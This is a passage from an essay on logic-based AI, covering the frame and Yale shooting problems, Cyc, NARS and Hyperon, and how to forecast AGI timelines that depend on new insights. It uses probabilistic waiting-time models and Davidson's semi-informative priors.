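E is all the facts in the program's knowledge base, and P is the property to be kept rare, here "abnormal". Z covers whatever may vary while P is made as rare as possible, such as the locations of things. P′ < P means that P′ applies to only some of the things that P applies to. The formula therefore means that P fits the known facts and that no smaller version of P would also fit them. Inference is harder in general than in ordinary predicate logic, because the formula quantifies over all possible properties P′ and not just over objects.

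Default logic reaches much the same result with a new kind of rule, which lets a program conclude "Tweety flies" from "Tweety is a bird" as long as this is consistent with everything else. Databases use a cruder form of the same idea. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), McCarthy gave the example of a list of Stanford students. If a name isn't on the list, a program concludes that the person is not a student, which is reasonable only if the list is complete.

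This seemed to solve the frame problem, because one general sentence could replace the 49,700 frame axioms: a property stays as it was unless the action is abnormal with respect to it.

### The Yale shooting problem

In 1986 Steve Hanks and McDermott, both at Yale, found that it didn't work. In their simple example, Fred is alive, and someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at him. Under the example's rules, shooting a loaded gun at Fred kills him, and every property stays as it was unless something abnormal happens.

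In the obvious history, the gun stays loaded during the wait and the shot kills Fred. In another, the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait and the shot does nothing. Each history contains one abnormality, since Fred doesn't stay alive through the shot in the first and the gun doesn't stay loaded through the wait in the second. Neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so both are as small as possible. Circumscription can therefore conclude only that either Fred died or the gun became unloaded. Default logic gives two competing sets of conclusions and no reason to prefer either.

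Compute had nothing to do with this failure, because the wrong answer followed from the definitions. Six years after the three formalisms appeared, a story with three actions showed that they didn't yet do one of the main jobs people wanted them for.

Researchers quickly proposed repairs, but some of these failed too. Yoav Shoham suggested preferring histories in which abnormal events happen as late as possible. This rule correctly predicts that Fred dies. But Henry Kautz pointed out that if someone parks a car and finds it gone two days later, the rule implies that it vanished at the last possible moment. A sensible person would conclude only that it disappeared at some time in those two days.

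Reiter's solution of 1991 went back to ordinary logic. For each property, he wrote a single successor-state axiom that lists everything that can make the property true and everything that can make it false. For the gun:

Loaded(Result(a, s)) ↔ a = load, or (Loaded(s) and a ≠ shoot)

The gun is loaded after an action if the action was loading it, or if the gun was already loaded and the action wasn't shooting. Waiting is neither loading nor shooting, so the gun stays loaded and the shot kills Fred. This one axiom covers every action, including hundreds that have nothing to do with guns. In the larger example above, 500 successor-state axioms and 100 statements of when each action is possible replace about 50,000 sentences.

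Reiter called this "a simple solution (sometimes)" in his title. The qualification matters because whoever writes the axioms has to know every cause of every change. Side effects remain awkward because a full axiom for the cup's location has to cover Mary carrying it, Mary carrying the tray it stands on, someone pushing the trolley with the tray on it, and so on.

McCarthy also objected that this kind of axiom gives up what he called elaboration tolerance, the ability to take in new information without redesign. If the author later adds an action, unload, frame axioms only require more sentences, but Reiter's old axiom implies that a gun stays loaded when someone unloads it, so the author has to rewrite the axiom. Software can do this from a list of effects, which makes it less of a nuisance in practice, but nobody can correct the system simply by telling it something.

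In 2004, McCarthy judged that the frame, qualification and ramification problems were "significantly solved", but that the extensions to simultaneous and continuous events were still not entirely satisfactory. "Significantly solved" seems fair for the frame problem in its narrow form. Reiter's paper came 22 years after the problem was named and combined earlier ideas by Edwin Pednault, Lenhart Schubert and others. This looks much more like the gradual, collective progress of genetics than like a breakthrough by one person such as Einstein.

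The 22-year gap may also have done less harm than its length suggests. STRIPS gave planners a usable shortcut after two years, and it is hard to name a common-sense system that would have succeeded in 1980 had Reiter's axioms been available.

### What the formalisms still assumed

The table of actions and properties works only when somebody has already decided what matters. McCarthy called this a bounded informatic situation and thought nearly all experimental work in AI took place in one. People usually face what he called the common sense informatic situation, in which nobody can fix the relevant facts in advance.

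His example is an exam question that asks how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The expected answer uses the difference in air pressure between the top and the bottom. But a student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, lower it on a string and measure the string, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. A program that grades these answers needs facts about falling bodies, shadows, string and janitors, and there is no obvious limit to what else it might need. Reiter's axioms help a program reason about a given list of actions, but they don't help it decide which actions belong on the list.

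Nonmonotonic reasoning was also supposed to help here by letting a program assume that only the factors that seem relevant are relevant. McCarthy expected this assumption to be difficult to formalise usefully, and he described the success of nonmonotonic logic as moderate. In 1986 he had hoped that a simple theory of abnormality would cover all the cases he cared about, but it didn't when he tried it.

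Some of the ideas that logic-based AI needed have not arrived. In his early paper on common sense, McCarthy promised that a program would state its own search strategies as explicit sentences, so that people could improve it by giving it advice. Almost 40 years later, he wrote that neither he nor anyone else had been able to get a start on this, although a colleague was about to report some progress. He wanted a general reasoning program that could take advice and then run at perhaps a twentieth of the speed of a program written specially for the task, but general theorem provers were very slow, and only very specialised programs were fast. The missing idea would have directly reduced the combinatorial explosion, and nobody working on it in 1958 could have guessed how long it would take.

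### Is most reasoning deduction?

Hanks and McDermott's result also changed McDermott's mind about the whole approach. In *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987), he argued against a programme he had contributed to for years. Hayes and others had proposed writing down large amounts of common-sense knowledge in logic before writing the programs that would use it. McDermott objected that this makes sense only if a good deal of thinking is deduction. If it is, researchers can judge a set of axioms by what follows from it, without running a program.

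A lot of useful thinking isn't deduction. If Mary finds a puddle under her cup, she suspects a crack, though nothing she knows implies that there is one, since somebody may have spilled the tea. Diagnosis, planning and explanation all involve guesses like this. Nonmonotonic logic was one attempt to extend deduction to such cases, but the Yale shooting problem had shown that its inventors couldn't tell what followed from their axioms just by looking at them. McDermott concluded that researchers had to write programs without waiting for the knowledge to be complete.

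One reply was to bring guessing into logic. David Poole and his colleagues treated an explanation as a set of assumptions that, together with the known facts, implies the observation. If Mary assumes that the cup is cracked, she can then use ordinary deduction to conclude from the known facts that there will be a puddle. This makes the form of the reasoning precise, but Mary can explain the puddle in many ways, and deduction alone gives no reason to prefer one. That choice usually depends on probabilities.

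When the Computer History Museum interviewer raised McDermott's criticism, McCarthy agreed that people often reach conclusions by means other than logic. He defended logic by saying that people recognise a correct logical argument when they see one, and can be persuaded that their own arguments are incomplete or wrong. This is true, but it mostly supports logic as a way to check conclusions, while McDermott was asking how a mind finds them.

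McCarthy also distinguished logic in general from any particular choice of predicates. If one set of predicates is inadequate, another might still succeed, and he suggested that pessimists try to prove a theorem about what logic can't express. The distinction is sound, but it makes the programme very hard to refute, because a defender can blame every failure on the predicates and wait for somebody to invent better ones.

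McCarthy (1998) made a more ambitious claim in the abstract for a Stanford lecture, *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*. He described problems of representation and reasoning that lie ahead whatever method people use. If he is right, neural networks would have to solve the same problems as logic-based systems, and the logicians' slow progress would not count against logic in particular.

Later evidence has counted against this claim, at least in its simplest form. Any general system has to cope with exceptions like penguins and dogs on leads, but language models now handle many such cases after training on text, though nobody gave them a theory of abnormality. They make mistakes, and nobody can prove what they will do in a new case. The formal work offered a guarantee that conclusions follow from stated assumptions, which is still useful for some purposes, but it doesn't seem to have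 been necessary for ordinary competence. McCarthy told the museum that logic is inevitable for AI in the same sense that calculus is inevitable for physical systems. The comparison is a good one, but people catch balls without knowing any calculus, which suggests that a system can also be competent without the formal theory.

### Cyc and the cost of writing everything down

Another response to the shortage of ideas was to build expert systems, which did without new ideas and applied rules drawn from interviews with specialists. In the 1970s, these programs showed that a few hundred rules could produce impressive results in a narrow field. McCarthy describes one of them, MYCIN, which diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood better than medical students did. Its concepts included bacteria, symptoms and treatments but not patients, doctors, hospitals or death, so its users had to supply the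 common sense.

Douglas Lenat, known for his work at Stanford on the Automated Mathematician, wanted to write down common-sense knowledge once, so that nobody else would have to. The Automated Mathematician was a program that, according to Johnson, in a sense reinvented arithmetic, including prime numbers. In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, whose staff would record in a formal language the things everyone knows but encyclopaedias leave out. Once Cyc had enough of this knowledge, it was supposed to learn the rest by reading. If Lenat was right, human-level AI depended mostly on the labour of entering that knowledge.

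In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 1995 he reported about a million axioms from roughly a hundred person-years of work. The staff had written about 10,000 axioms per person-year, compared with the 700 or so rules per person-year that his estimate implied. The comparison is rough, because many of the axioms were probably simpler than what he had called rules. Cyc already had four times as many statements as he had estimated it would need, but it wasn't finished. Lenat had misjudged either how many statements Cyc needed or whether writing statements would be enough.

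According to slides by Lenat (2019), Cyc had taken 2,000 person-years and $200 million after 35 years. The labour was nearly six times the original estimate, and Cyc by then contained tens of millions of assertions.

Lenat's side considered this a success. The slides for a talk in SPE's *Why AI is only Half the Answer* (2018) describe Cyc as "more or less done", with each new application requiring only slight additions to its knowledge. Cycorp, the company that took over the project in the 1990s, sold applications to businesses and government agencies for decades, which suggests that some customers found the system useful.

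McCarthy sympathised with the project but was less impressed by Cyc's common sense. He told the Computer History Museum that he had asked people to do various things for him in Cyc and that it had never really worked out. When asked to arrange a dinner, Cyc could work out that a dinner needs a table and silverware, but not that it needs one table but a set of silverware for each guest. He added that this was quite some time ago and that Cyc might have improved. He thought the effort worthwhile and said Lenat had made "a real good try".

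The harshest assessment is Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc* (2025), a history based on extensive archival research. Liu concludes that Lenat's attempt to reach general intelligence by scaling up symbolic logic failed, and that after about 30 million assertions Cyc showed no evidence of general intelligence. He also criticizes Cycorp's secrecy, which kept outsiders from testing the system properly. That criticism is fair, but the lack of testing also makes it hard for outsiders to judge what Cyc could or couldn't do. Still, a company that had a machine with human-level common sense would have had a strong reason to show it.

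Lenat died in August 2023, shortly after he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. They list 16 abilities a trustworthy system should have, such as explaining its conclusions, weighing arguments for and against, and tracking the context in which a statement is true. They argue that language models lack many of these and that Cyc shows how to provide them. Their evidence is worked examples and Cyc's design, not scores on public tests. It supports the claim that explicit reasoning has useful properties much better than the claim that Cyc was close to general intelligence.

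### Did labour replace insight?

One of Lenat's slides comes close to stating both common claims about neural and logic-based AI. He wrote that neural networks had been held up by the lack of fast processors, cheap storage, training data and convolution, and logic-based systems by the lack of solutions to context, inconsistency, inefficiency and 147 other obstacles. He was promoting his own solutions, so the number 150 deserves some suspicion, and convolution is an idea that doesn't belong with the hardware. But by Lenat's own account, Cyc needed new ideas as well as labour.

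Context is a good example. A single consistent set of facts can't include both that vampires don't exist and that Dracula is a vampire. Lenat's team gave up on keeping all of Cyc's facts consistent and divided them into microtheories, each consistent within itself. Cyc then has to choose which microtheories apply to a question. McCarthy had listed contexts among the things that logic still needed to formalise and described the subject as just beginning. Lenat's team devised microtheories because they needed a way to handle context before theorists had a good one.

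The inefficiency of logical inference led to a similar response. Lenat and Marcus describe over a thousand special-purpose reasoning modules, each of which handles one kind of inference quickly. The modules are a practical answer to the combinatorial explosion, but people had to write them. McCarthy wanted nearly the opposite, a general reasoner that could take advice.

So Cyc doesn't cleanly test whether labour can replace insight. Its failure to reach general intelligence could mean either that it needed ten times more knowledge or that some idea was missing. The first explanation became harder to believe as the collection grew to about 120 times the original estimate and Cyc still couldn't learn most things by reading. McCarthy wrote in *The Logical Road to Human Level AI* (2005), the announcement of a talk, that no existing program could learn any branch of science from textbooks on the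 web.

McCarthy, however, saw this labour as a source of insight. He told the Computer History Museum that formalising particular areas of common sense was the best way to find out which ideas were missing. One problem he recommended was Ernest Davis's birthday present problem, in which two people plan a present for a third and must not discuss it in front of her. A good formalisation would need some general notion of secrecy. McCarthy guessed that about 20 such areas would be needed before general common sense made progress, and that someone who looked at ten finished ones might notice that there were really only three. A forecaster could count the finished areas, but could not know how many it would take to reveal such a pattern, or whether any number would.

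He was also sure that no learning program would pick up the concept of secrecy from experience. Language models now answer questions about surprise presents quite well. They learned this from text in which people keep secrets, without anyone formalising the concept.

### NARS and OpenCog Hyperon

Some researchers still try to build general intelligence around a logic. The two best-known projects drop the assumption that a system's knowledge is certain.

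Pei Wang has developed NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, since the 1980s. He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources, and he designed a logic for that condition. Each statement carries two numbers instead of a simple true or false. With w pieces of evidence, of which w⁺ are positive, these are:

frequency f = w⁺/w and confidence c = w/(w + 1)

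Suppose the system has seen ten birds and nine of them flew. "Birds fly" then has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 10/11, or 0.91. If the system is told that Tweety is a bird, with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9, it multiplies the two frequencies to get 0.9 for "Tweety flies", and multiplies all four numbers to get a confidence of about 0.74. It then sees ten penguins, none of which flies. With this evidence added, "birds fly" has a frequency of 9/20, or 0.45, and a confidence of 20/21, or 0.95. The system treats the first penguin as more evidence, whereas in ordinary logic it would have produced a contradiction.

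NARS also gives each statement and task a priority and spends most of its limited time on the high-priority ones. It can therefore answer at any moment with whatever it has found so far. It avoids the combinatorial explosion because it doesn't attempt a full search, but it can miss conclusions that its knowledge supports. Confidence also shrinks with every step in a chain of inference. If each link has a frequency and confidence of 0.9, little confidence is left after five or six links. That is reasonable for guesses about birds, but it makes the method unsuitable for long proofs.

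The published evidence for NARS comes from small tasks. Ali Beikmohammadi and Sindri Magnússon (2023) compared one implementation with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, in simple simulated environments and found it competitive, particularly where actions had random results. Robert Johansson (2024) trained the same implementation on the kind of tasks psychologists use to study conditioning in animals, and it learned them. These results suggest that the logic can support learning from experience, but they provide little evidence about whether it would scale to language, science or anything else that AGI requires.

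Ben Goertzel and his colleagues describe the other project in *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023). Hyperon stores knowledge and programs together in one large network of linked expressions, written in a language called MeTTa. Several methods work on this shared store, including a probabilistic logic, an evolutionary procedure that generates programs, and neural networks. The central claim is that these methods will help each other. For example, when the logic has too many possible inferences to try, the system may be able to use statistical patterns in the store to choose among them.

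Hyperon is largely a rewrite of an older system, OpenCog, partly to make it run on a much larger scale. So its builders seem to believe that they already have many of the necessary ideas and that part of what remains is engineering and compute. If they are right, this logic-based route would be easier to forecast than McCarthy thought. But the systems that led the general benchmarks in 2025 and 2026 were neural networks, and neither Hyperon nor NARS has results of that breadth. Hyperon's main claim is also hard to test on a small scale, because its methods are supposed to help each other most when the shared store is large.

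## Can the arrival of an insight be forecast?

McCarthy thought nobody could say when the missing ideas of logic-based AI would come, and Armstrong and Sotala apply the same reasoning to any forecast of AGI that depends on insight. They think people predict grind fairly well. Managers can usually estimate how long a project will take, at least if they aren't working on it themselves. Even video games, which need a lot of creative design, are usually late but not absurdly late. Each finished project of this kind helps people predict how long the next will take.

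Armstrong and Sotala's example of an insight is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Nobody has proved it, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will. Its age is some evidence that a proof isn't close, but a forecast based on that would need very wide error bars. Armstrong and Sotala add that insights in AI are even harder to forecast, because the Riemann hypothesis has an exact statement and lacks only a proof, whereas nobody knows what the missing insights in AI are.

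This is only partly true of logic-based AI, where researchers stated the frame problem clearly long before they solved it. But nobody had a complete list of such problems, and some, like the Yale shooting problem, came as a surprise.

Stating a problem clearly doesn't help much in predicting when it will be solved. In the early 1920s, the mathematician David Hilbert reportedly told an audience that all of them would probably see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem. He thought none would see a proof that a certain number is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. MIRI repeats the story in a 2013 post on forecasting AI because Hilbert got the order backwards. The transcendence proof came within a few years, Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's theorem in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis is still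 open.

### How good are the experts?

The 95 dated predictions of human-level AI that Armstrong and Sotala collected often differ by 50 years or more. They also claimed that experts' predictions looked just like everybody else's. About a third of the experts' predictions, and a slightly larger share of the others', were for 16 to 25 years ahead.

AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, found that the comparison was a mistake because Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their own spreadsheet, and both of them agreed. The column recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, and "expert authority" seems to have meant that the forecaster gave an expert opinion without explaining it. Moravec and Kurzweil appear in both groups because they sometimes gave reasons and sometimes did not. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by profession, 54% of those from AGI researchers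 were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. These percentages are based on few predictions, and they show that AGI researchers were more optimistic but not whether they were more accurate.

The argument about grind and insight doesn't depend on this comparison, so the correction doesn't affect it. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, still judged experts to be generally overconfident about AI and found that models did better than expert judgement.

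In computer chess, extending a trend gave a better forecast than most experts did. At the 1989 world championship for chess programs, somebody asked 43 participants when a program would beat the human champion. According to MIRI, one gave the right year, 1997. Thirteen guessed too early, 28 guessed too late (eleven of them by 13 years or more), and one answered "never". Extending the trend in the programs' strength gave almost exactly the right date. But by then progress in chess mostly required steady work rather than new insight, and nobody has found a similar trend that leads to AGI.

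### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper made a more radical argument, which would rule out any forecast of insight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he reasoned that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results, so a society can't predict its own future knowledge. Since new knowledge strongly affects history, he concluded that nobody can predict the course of history either. He was arguing against historicism, the belief that history follows laws that can be used to predict the future.

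The argument works well for the content of an idea. If somebody could describe on Monday, in full detail, the proof a mathematician will find on Friday, the proof would already exist on Monday. Likewise, nobody in 1969 could have predicted Reiter's solution to the frame problem in detail without solving the problem.

A forecaster doesn't need to know an idea's content to give a probability for its date. Physicists can't say when a particular radioactive atom will decay, yet they know the chance that it will decay within a year. Someone in 1969 could likewise have given the frame problem a 50% chance of being solved by 1990. That estimate might have been good or bad, but it would not have been contradictory.

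Popper's distinction between laws and trends is a better objection to such estimates. A law holds universally, while a trend can change or reverse when the conditions behind it change. He thought long-range scientific prophecies work only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, like the solar system, and research is none of these. The decay rate of an atom follows from a law, but the rate at which people have had ideas is only a trend, which may change with the number of researchers, their tools and their funding.

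This is a good reason to distrust any single figure for the rate, but it applies just as much to the growth of compute, which is also only a trend.

### A model of waiting

The simplest model treats an insight like the radioactive atom. Its hazard rate is the chance per year that it arrives, given that it hasn't arrived yet. Suppose that logic-based AGI needs three more insights, one after another, and that each has a constant hazard rate of 1/15 per year once the previous one has arrived. (The figures are invented.) For each insight:

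P(wait longer than t years) = e^(−t/15)

The average wait is 15 years, with a standard deviation of 15 years. There is a 28% chance of waiting less than 5 years and a 14% chance of waiting more than 30. The chance of success in any year does not depend on the time already waited, so after 20 years without success the expected remaining wait is still 15 years.

The average waits for the three insights add up to 45 years. If the waits are independent, their variances also add, so the total has a standard deviation of √(3 × 15²), or about 26 years. There is an 80% probability that the total is between about 16 and 80 years. If the engineering from the first section's example followed, the waits for the insights would account for 96% of the variance in the final date.

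Now suppose that the same 45 years consist of 100 small steps, each with an average wait of 0.45 years. The standard deviation falls to 4.5 years and the 80% range to 39–51. In general, n equal steps with a total average of M years have a standard deviation of:

M / √n

Grind is easier to predict than insight mainly because it consists of many small steps, and early and late finishes mostly cancel out. Each step can still be as uncertain, relative to its length, as a great insight. The average date is the same in both cases, so a project that depends on insight need not be further away than one that depends on grind.

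The delays cancel out only if they are independent, but a project's steps often share a cause of delay, such as a manager who underestimated all of them. If the pace of the whole project is uncertain by 30%, the standard deviation for the 100 steps rises from 4.5 to about 14 years. Cyc took nearly six times the labour that Lenat had estimated, although writing axioms looked like a clear case of grind. Forecasts of grind are therefore better than forecasts of insight mainly when somebody has done similar work before.

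Progress also reduces the uncertainty less than one might expect. After two of the three insights have arrived, the remaining wait averages 15 years, with an 80% range of about 1.6 to 35. This range spans fewer years than the original one, but it is wider relative to the average wait. Someone watching the field then could not tell whether the final insight was a month or 30 years away.

### When the assumptions change

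A constant, known hazard rate is convenient but hard to believe. The table shows how the forecast changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Median wait (years) | 80% range (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 small steps, 45 years on average | 45 | 39–51 |
| Three insights, 15 years each on average | 40 | 16–80 |
| Three insights, each averaging 5 or 25 years, nobody knows which | 27 | 8–107 |
| Three insights, effort grows 5% a year | 22 | 12–32 |
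| One insight, 45 years on average | 31 | 5–104 |
| Any one of five such insights | 6 | 1–21 |

In the row with an unknown rate, the field is equally likely to be quick, with 5 years per insight, or slow, with 25. The overall average is still 45 years, but the standard deviation rises from 26 to 43 because the forecaster now has to allow for a wrong rate as well as bad luck. If the first insight has not arrived after 20 years, the probability that the field is slow rises from 50% to 96%. With a known rate, the forecaster would learn nothing about the future from the same 20 years.

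Armstrong and Sotala mention that several different insights might each be enough for AI. This would make AGI easier to forecast, though they want good grounds for assuming it. With five independent alternatives, each with an average wait of 45 years, the first arrives after 9 years on average. The range narrows to about 20 years, but it is as wide as before relative to the average wait. If all five ideas depend on the same missing piece, having five hardly helps. Logic-based AGI can arrive only by routes that go through logic, so its date should be later and more spread out than the date for AGI of any kind.

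Growing effort can make an even larger difference. Suppose that the hazard rate is proportional to the number of researchers, and that this number grows 5% a year. Then t calendar years contain as much work as

(e^(0.05t) − 1) / 0.05

years at the original pace. Work that would have taken 80 years now takes 32, so the long tail of late dates shrinks most.

If the number of researchers falls by 5% a year, all future work adds up to only 20 years of work at the original pace, and the chance that all three insights ever arrive is about 15%. Such a decline is a real possibility for logic-based AI, because its researchers can move to neural networks. A forecast for logic-based AGI therefore depends partly on how well neural networks do.

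Twice as many researchers may not find an idea twice as fast, because some will duplicate each other's work and the easiest ideas may already have been found.

### How long conjectures stay open

Forecasting insights without invented numbers requires a record of how long people have waited for ideas. Mathematical conjectures are convenient because they usually have clear start and end dates. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports data that AI Impacts collected from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020.

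Many conjectures were still open, and leaving them out would make the typical wait look too short. AI Impacts used a standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts a conjecture that has been open for 40 years as one that takes more than 40 years. The share still open over time closely followed an exponential curve, with half the conjectures open after 117 years and about a quarter after 234. On that curve, an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year, however long it has already been open.

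The good fit is somewhat surprising. If some conjectures are much easier than others, the easy ones should be resolved first, and the hazard rate for the rest should decline. But mathematicians develop better tools over time, which should raise the rate. The two effects may roughly cancel, though there are also few data points for the longest waits.

Bergal points out that people may remember an old conjecture better if somebody solved it, which would make waits in the sample look too short. Conjectures may also become famous because they are hard, which would make waits look too long. The rate at which conjectures are solved may also be changing. The Decoder reports in *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* that OpenAI published a counterexample in May 2026 to a conjecture that had been open since 1946.

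If logic-based AGI needed only one idea as hard as a notable conjecture, this rate would give it a 26% chance of arriving within 50 years. If it needed three, one after another, the chance would be about 0.3%. So even if the rate is right, the forecast depends heavily on the number of missing ideas, which nobody knows. An AI researcher also has to find the right question first, and the data on conjectures don't account for that step.

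### Ideas that are in the air

Some historians and sociologists of science think that great ideas are more predictable than they look, because several people often have the same one independently. For example, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton claimed in 1961 that all discoveries are in principle multiple, and that a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. Part of his evidence was that other people later made many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries without having seen his unpublished work. Merton (1963) complained that scholars kept rediscovering that multiple discoveries are common without taking the idea any further.

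If Merton is right, an insight depends less on one person's genius than on whether the field has advanced far enough for someone to have it. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, similarly describes the concept as placing discovery in a community that exchanges ideas. Losing any one researcher would then delay an idea only slightly.

The waiting model helps interpret this evidence. Suppose ten groups each have a 1% chance per year of finding an idea. The first succeeds after 10 years on average, and the next follows about 11 years later. If the second discovery usually comes within a year or two of the first, a constant low chance fits poorly. More likely, the chance was close to zero until an earlier result, instrument or method made the idea reachable, and then rose steeply. A forecaster who knew what an idea depended on could watch for those earlier results.

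People usually recognise that an idea was ready to be discovered only after somebody has had it. Independent discovery may also be less common than the famous cases suggest. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* concludes from the research that it is relatively common for ideas known to be big, but much less common for others. The insights that AGI needs would presumably be big, which is mildly encouraging for a forecaster.

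Logic-based AI had something like a multiple discovery in 1980, when one issue of a journal contained three ways to formalise rules with exceptions. The inventors may well have influenced each other, but the timing still suggests that the field was ready for that idea. None of the three solved the frame problem, so the field was evidently not ready for a solution to it.

### Seventy years without success

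Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to forecast AGI without judging which ideas are missing. He imagined a person isolated since 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, who hears each year only how much research is going on and that AGI hasn't arrived. He then asked what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

He started with Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has failed to happen in each of n trials, and every possible success rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). After 64 failed years up to 2020, the chance for 2021 is 1/66. Applying the rule year by year gives a total chance of about 20% by the end of 2036.

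Davidson rejected this result because the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. He replaced it with a rule whose simplest form is:

chance of success next year = 1 / (N + n)

Here 1/N is the probability one would have given to success in the first year. This makes N the most important number, and Davidson estimated it by comparing AGI with other achievements. He thought the most informative comparison was with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to develop. Eleven successful examples had taken a median of 75 years, though this leaves out the failures. He also used the data on conjectures, which put 1/N at about 1/170, but he rated them the least informative of his four comparisons. He settled on 1/300 as his central estimate and 1/1,000 to 1/100 as a plausible range.

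With N equal to 300, 64 years of failure reduce the yearly chance of success only from 1/300 to 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%. A person who already expected the job to take centuries learns little from a few decades without success. Seventy years of failure are therefore only weak evidence against someone like McCarthy, who thought it might take 500 years, though they are strong evidence against the early optimists. This weakens the common criticism that logic-based AI has had its chance.

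Davidson's forecast covers AGI by any route, but his simplest rule can also be applied to logic-based AGI alone. Counting from McCarthy's 1958 paper, attempts had failed for 68 years by 2026. If N is 300, the chance of success in the next year is 1/368, and the chance reaches 10% within 41 years, 50% within 367, and 90% within about 3,300. If N is 100, the median falls to 167 years. In this version of the model, the upper end of the 80% range is always 81 times the lower end. McCarthy's own range, five to five hundred years, had a ratio of 100, which is about as precise as this method allows.

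The forecast also depends on what counts as a trial. A calendar year is a natural unit, but Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. This is more cautious than the assumption behind the 5% growth row in the table, which gives every researcher-year the same chance of success. Under Davidson's version, if the field grows by a steady percentage, the yearly chance of success still falls, but only because of past failures. A logic-based field that stayed the same size would get fewer trials every year.

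His third version counts each 1% increase in the compute used for the largest AI system. His central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4% when counting calendar years, 8% when counting researcher-years and 15% when counting compute. Combining them, and allowing some probability that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. Compute gives the highest figure because he expected it to grow fastest. Counting compute makes sense for neural networks but would be hard to justify for logic-based AGI if the main obstacle is a missing idea.

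The compute version of Davidson's forecast quickly became outdated. In his conservative scenario, the largest training run in 2036 would use about 2,200 times as much compute as GPT-3. Grok 4 had already used about 1,700 times as much by 2025. Under his rules, those years count only as hundreds more failed trials, even though the systems trained during them became far more capable. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI is to AGI, and he lists this as a weakness. The omission is a much bigger weakness for neural networks in 2026 than it was in 2021. It matters less for logic-based AGI, where nobody has a good measure of the remaining distance.

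A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the framework, raised the more basic objection that the method is useless because a "first trial" of AGI isn't clear enough to have a sensible probability. Davidson defends the trials as only a convenient way to describe a spread of possible dates, and says the choice of inputs drives the result. This answers the technical complaint, but Davidson is also conceding that most of the forecast comes from the forecaster's judgement of how hard AGI is.

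He also tested models in which success requires several steps in sequence. The yearly chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After about 50 years, these models agreed with the simple model to within a factor of two, because they don't specify how many steps remain, and there may be only one. Someone who was sure that three insights were still missing would give a much lower chance of success in the next decade.

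### Is intelligence simple?

The number of missing insights may depend on what intelligence is like. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, call intelligence intelligible if efficient methods for it follow from simple general principles like those of physics. At the other extreme, intelligence would be a collection of special-case tricks, each useful for a different task. Some psychologists see the human mind this way and compare it to a Swiss army knife.

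If intelligence is highly intelligible, Salamon and colleagues expect human-level AI to come from a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning. People might also understand the design well enough to prove that it is safe. If intelligence is a collection of tricks, they expect gradual progress from better hardware and more special-case methods. They expect the resulting systems to be too complicated for such proofs.

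In the waiting model, intelligibility affects n, the number of steps. The range of likely dates is wider if AGI requires a few deep principles (a small n) than if it requires thousands of tricks (a large n). So the simpler the theory that people hope will make logic-based AGI transparent, the harder it is to predict when somebody will find it.

A breakthrough need not produce AGI immediately. In the version of McCarthy's joke that Salamon and colleagues quote, the conceptual breakthroughs are followed by a fraction of a Manhattan Project, and outsiders might notice a project of that size.

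Part of the evidence is theoretical. If computing power were unlimited, a program that fits easily in 100 lines of Python could learn to predict any data source as well as any other program could. In a sense, then, general intelligence has a simple description. But theorem proving also has a simple description, exhaustive search, which combinatorial explosion makes useless for long proofs. A short program that needs infinite compute is therefore only weak evidence that an efficient one would also be short.

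The "no free lunch" theorems, however, show that no learning method is better than all others in every possible world. A method succeeds when its assumptions suit its environment. Human intelligence might therefore depend on many adaptations to the human environment. It might instead depend on a few regularities that occur almost everywhere, in which case it could still be simple.

Evidence from animals seems more useful. Brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. Salamon and colleagues argue that we would expect this correlation if evolution could make animals smarter by adding more of the same brain structures. If every gain in intelligence needed a new trick, adding more of these structures would not help, just as no simple edit to the first half of a phone book will produce the numbers in the second half.

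This is a reasonable argument for a repeatable design, but a repeatable design doesn't imply a sudden breakthrough. If more brain tissue gives more intelligence, more hardware may do the same for a machine, and progress after the first discovery could be gradual. Salamon and colleagues would expect hardware to be added gradually if intelligence is not intelligible. The evidence from brain size is equally consistent with a simple principle and with gradual gains from hardware.

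Complex learning evolved separately in crows, parrots, elephants, primates, and octopuses and their relatives. The common ancestor of humans and octopuses was something like a flatworm, so complex learning seems to have evolved fairly easily from there. But crows and octopuses don't do science, so this is better evidence about learning than about human-level intelligence. It also doesn't show that people could state the principle, because evolution can produce a working brain without a theory of it.

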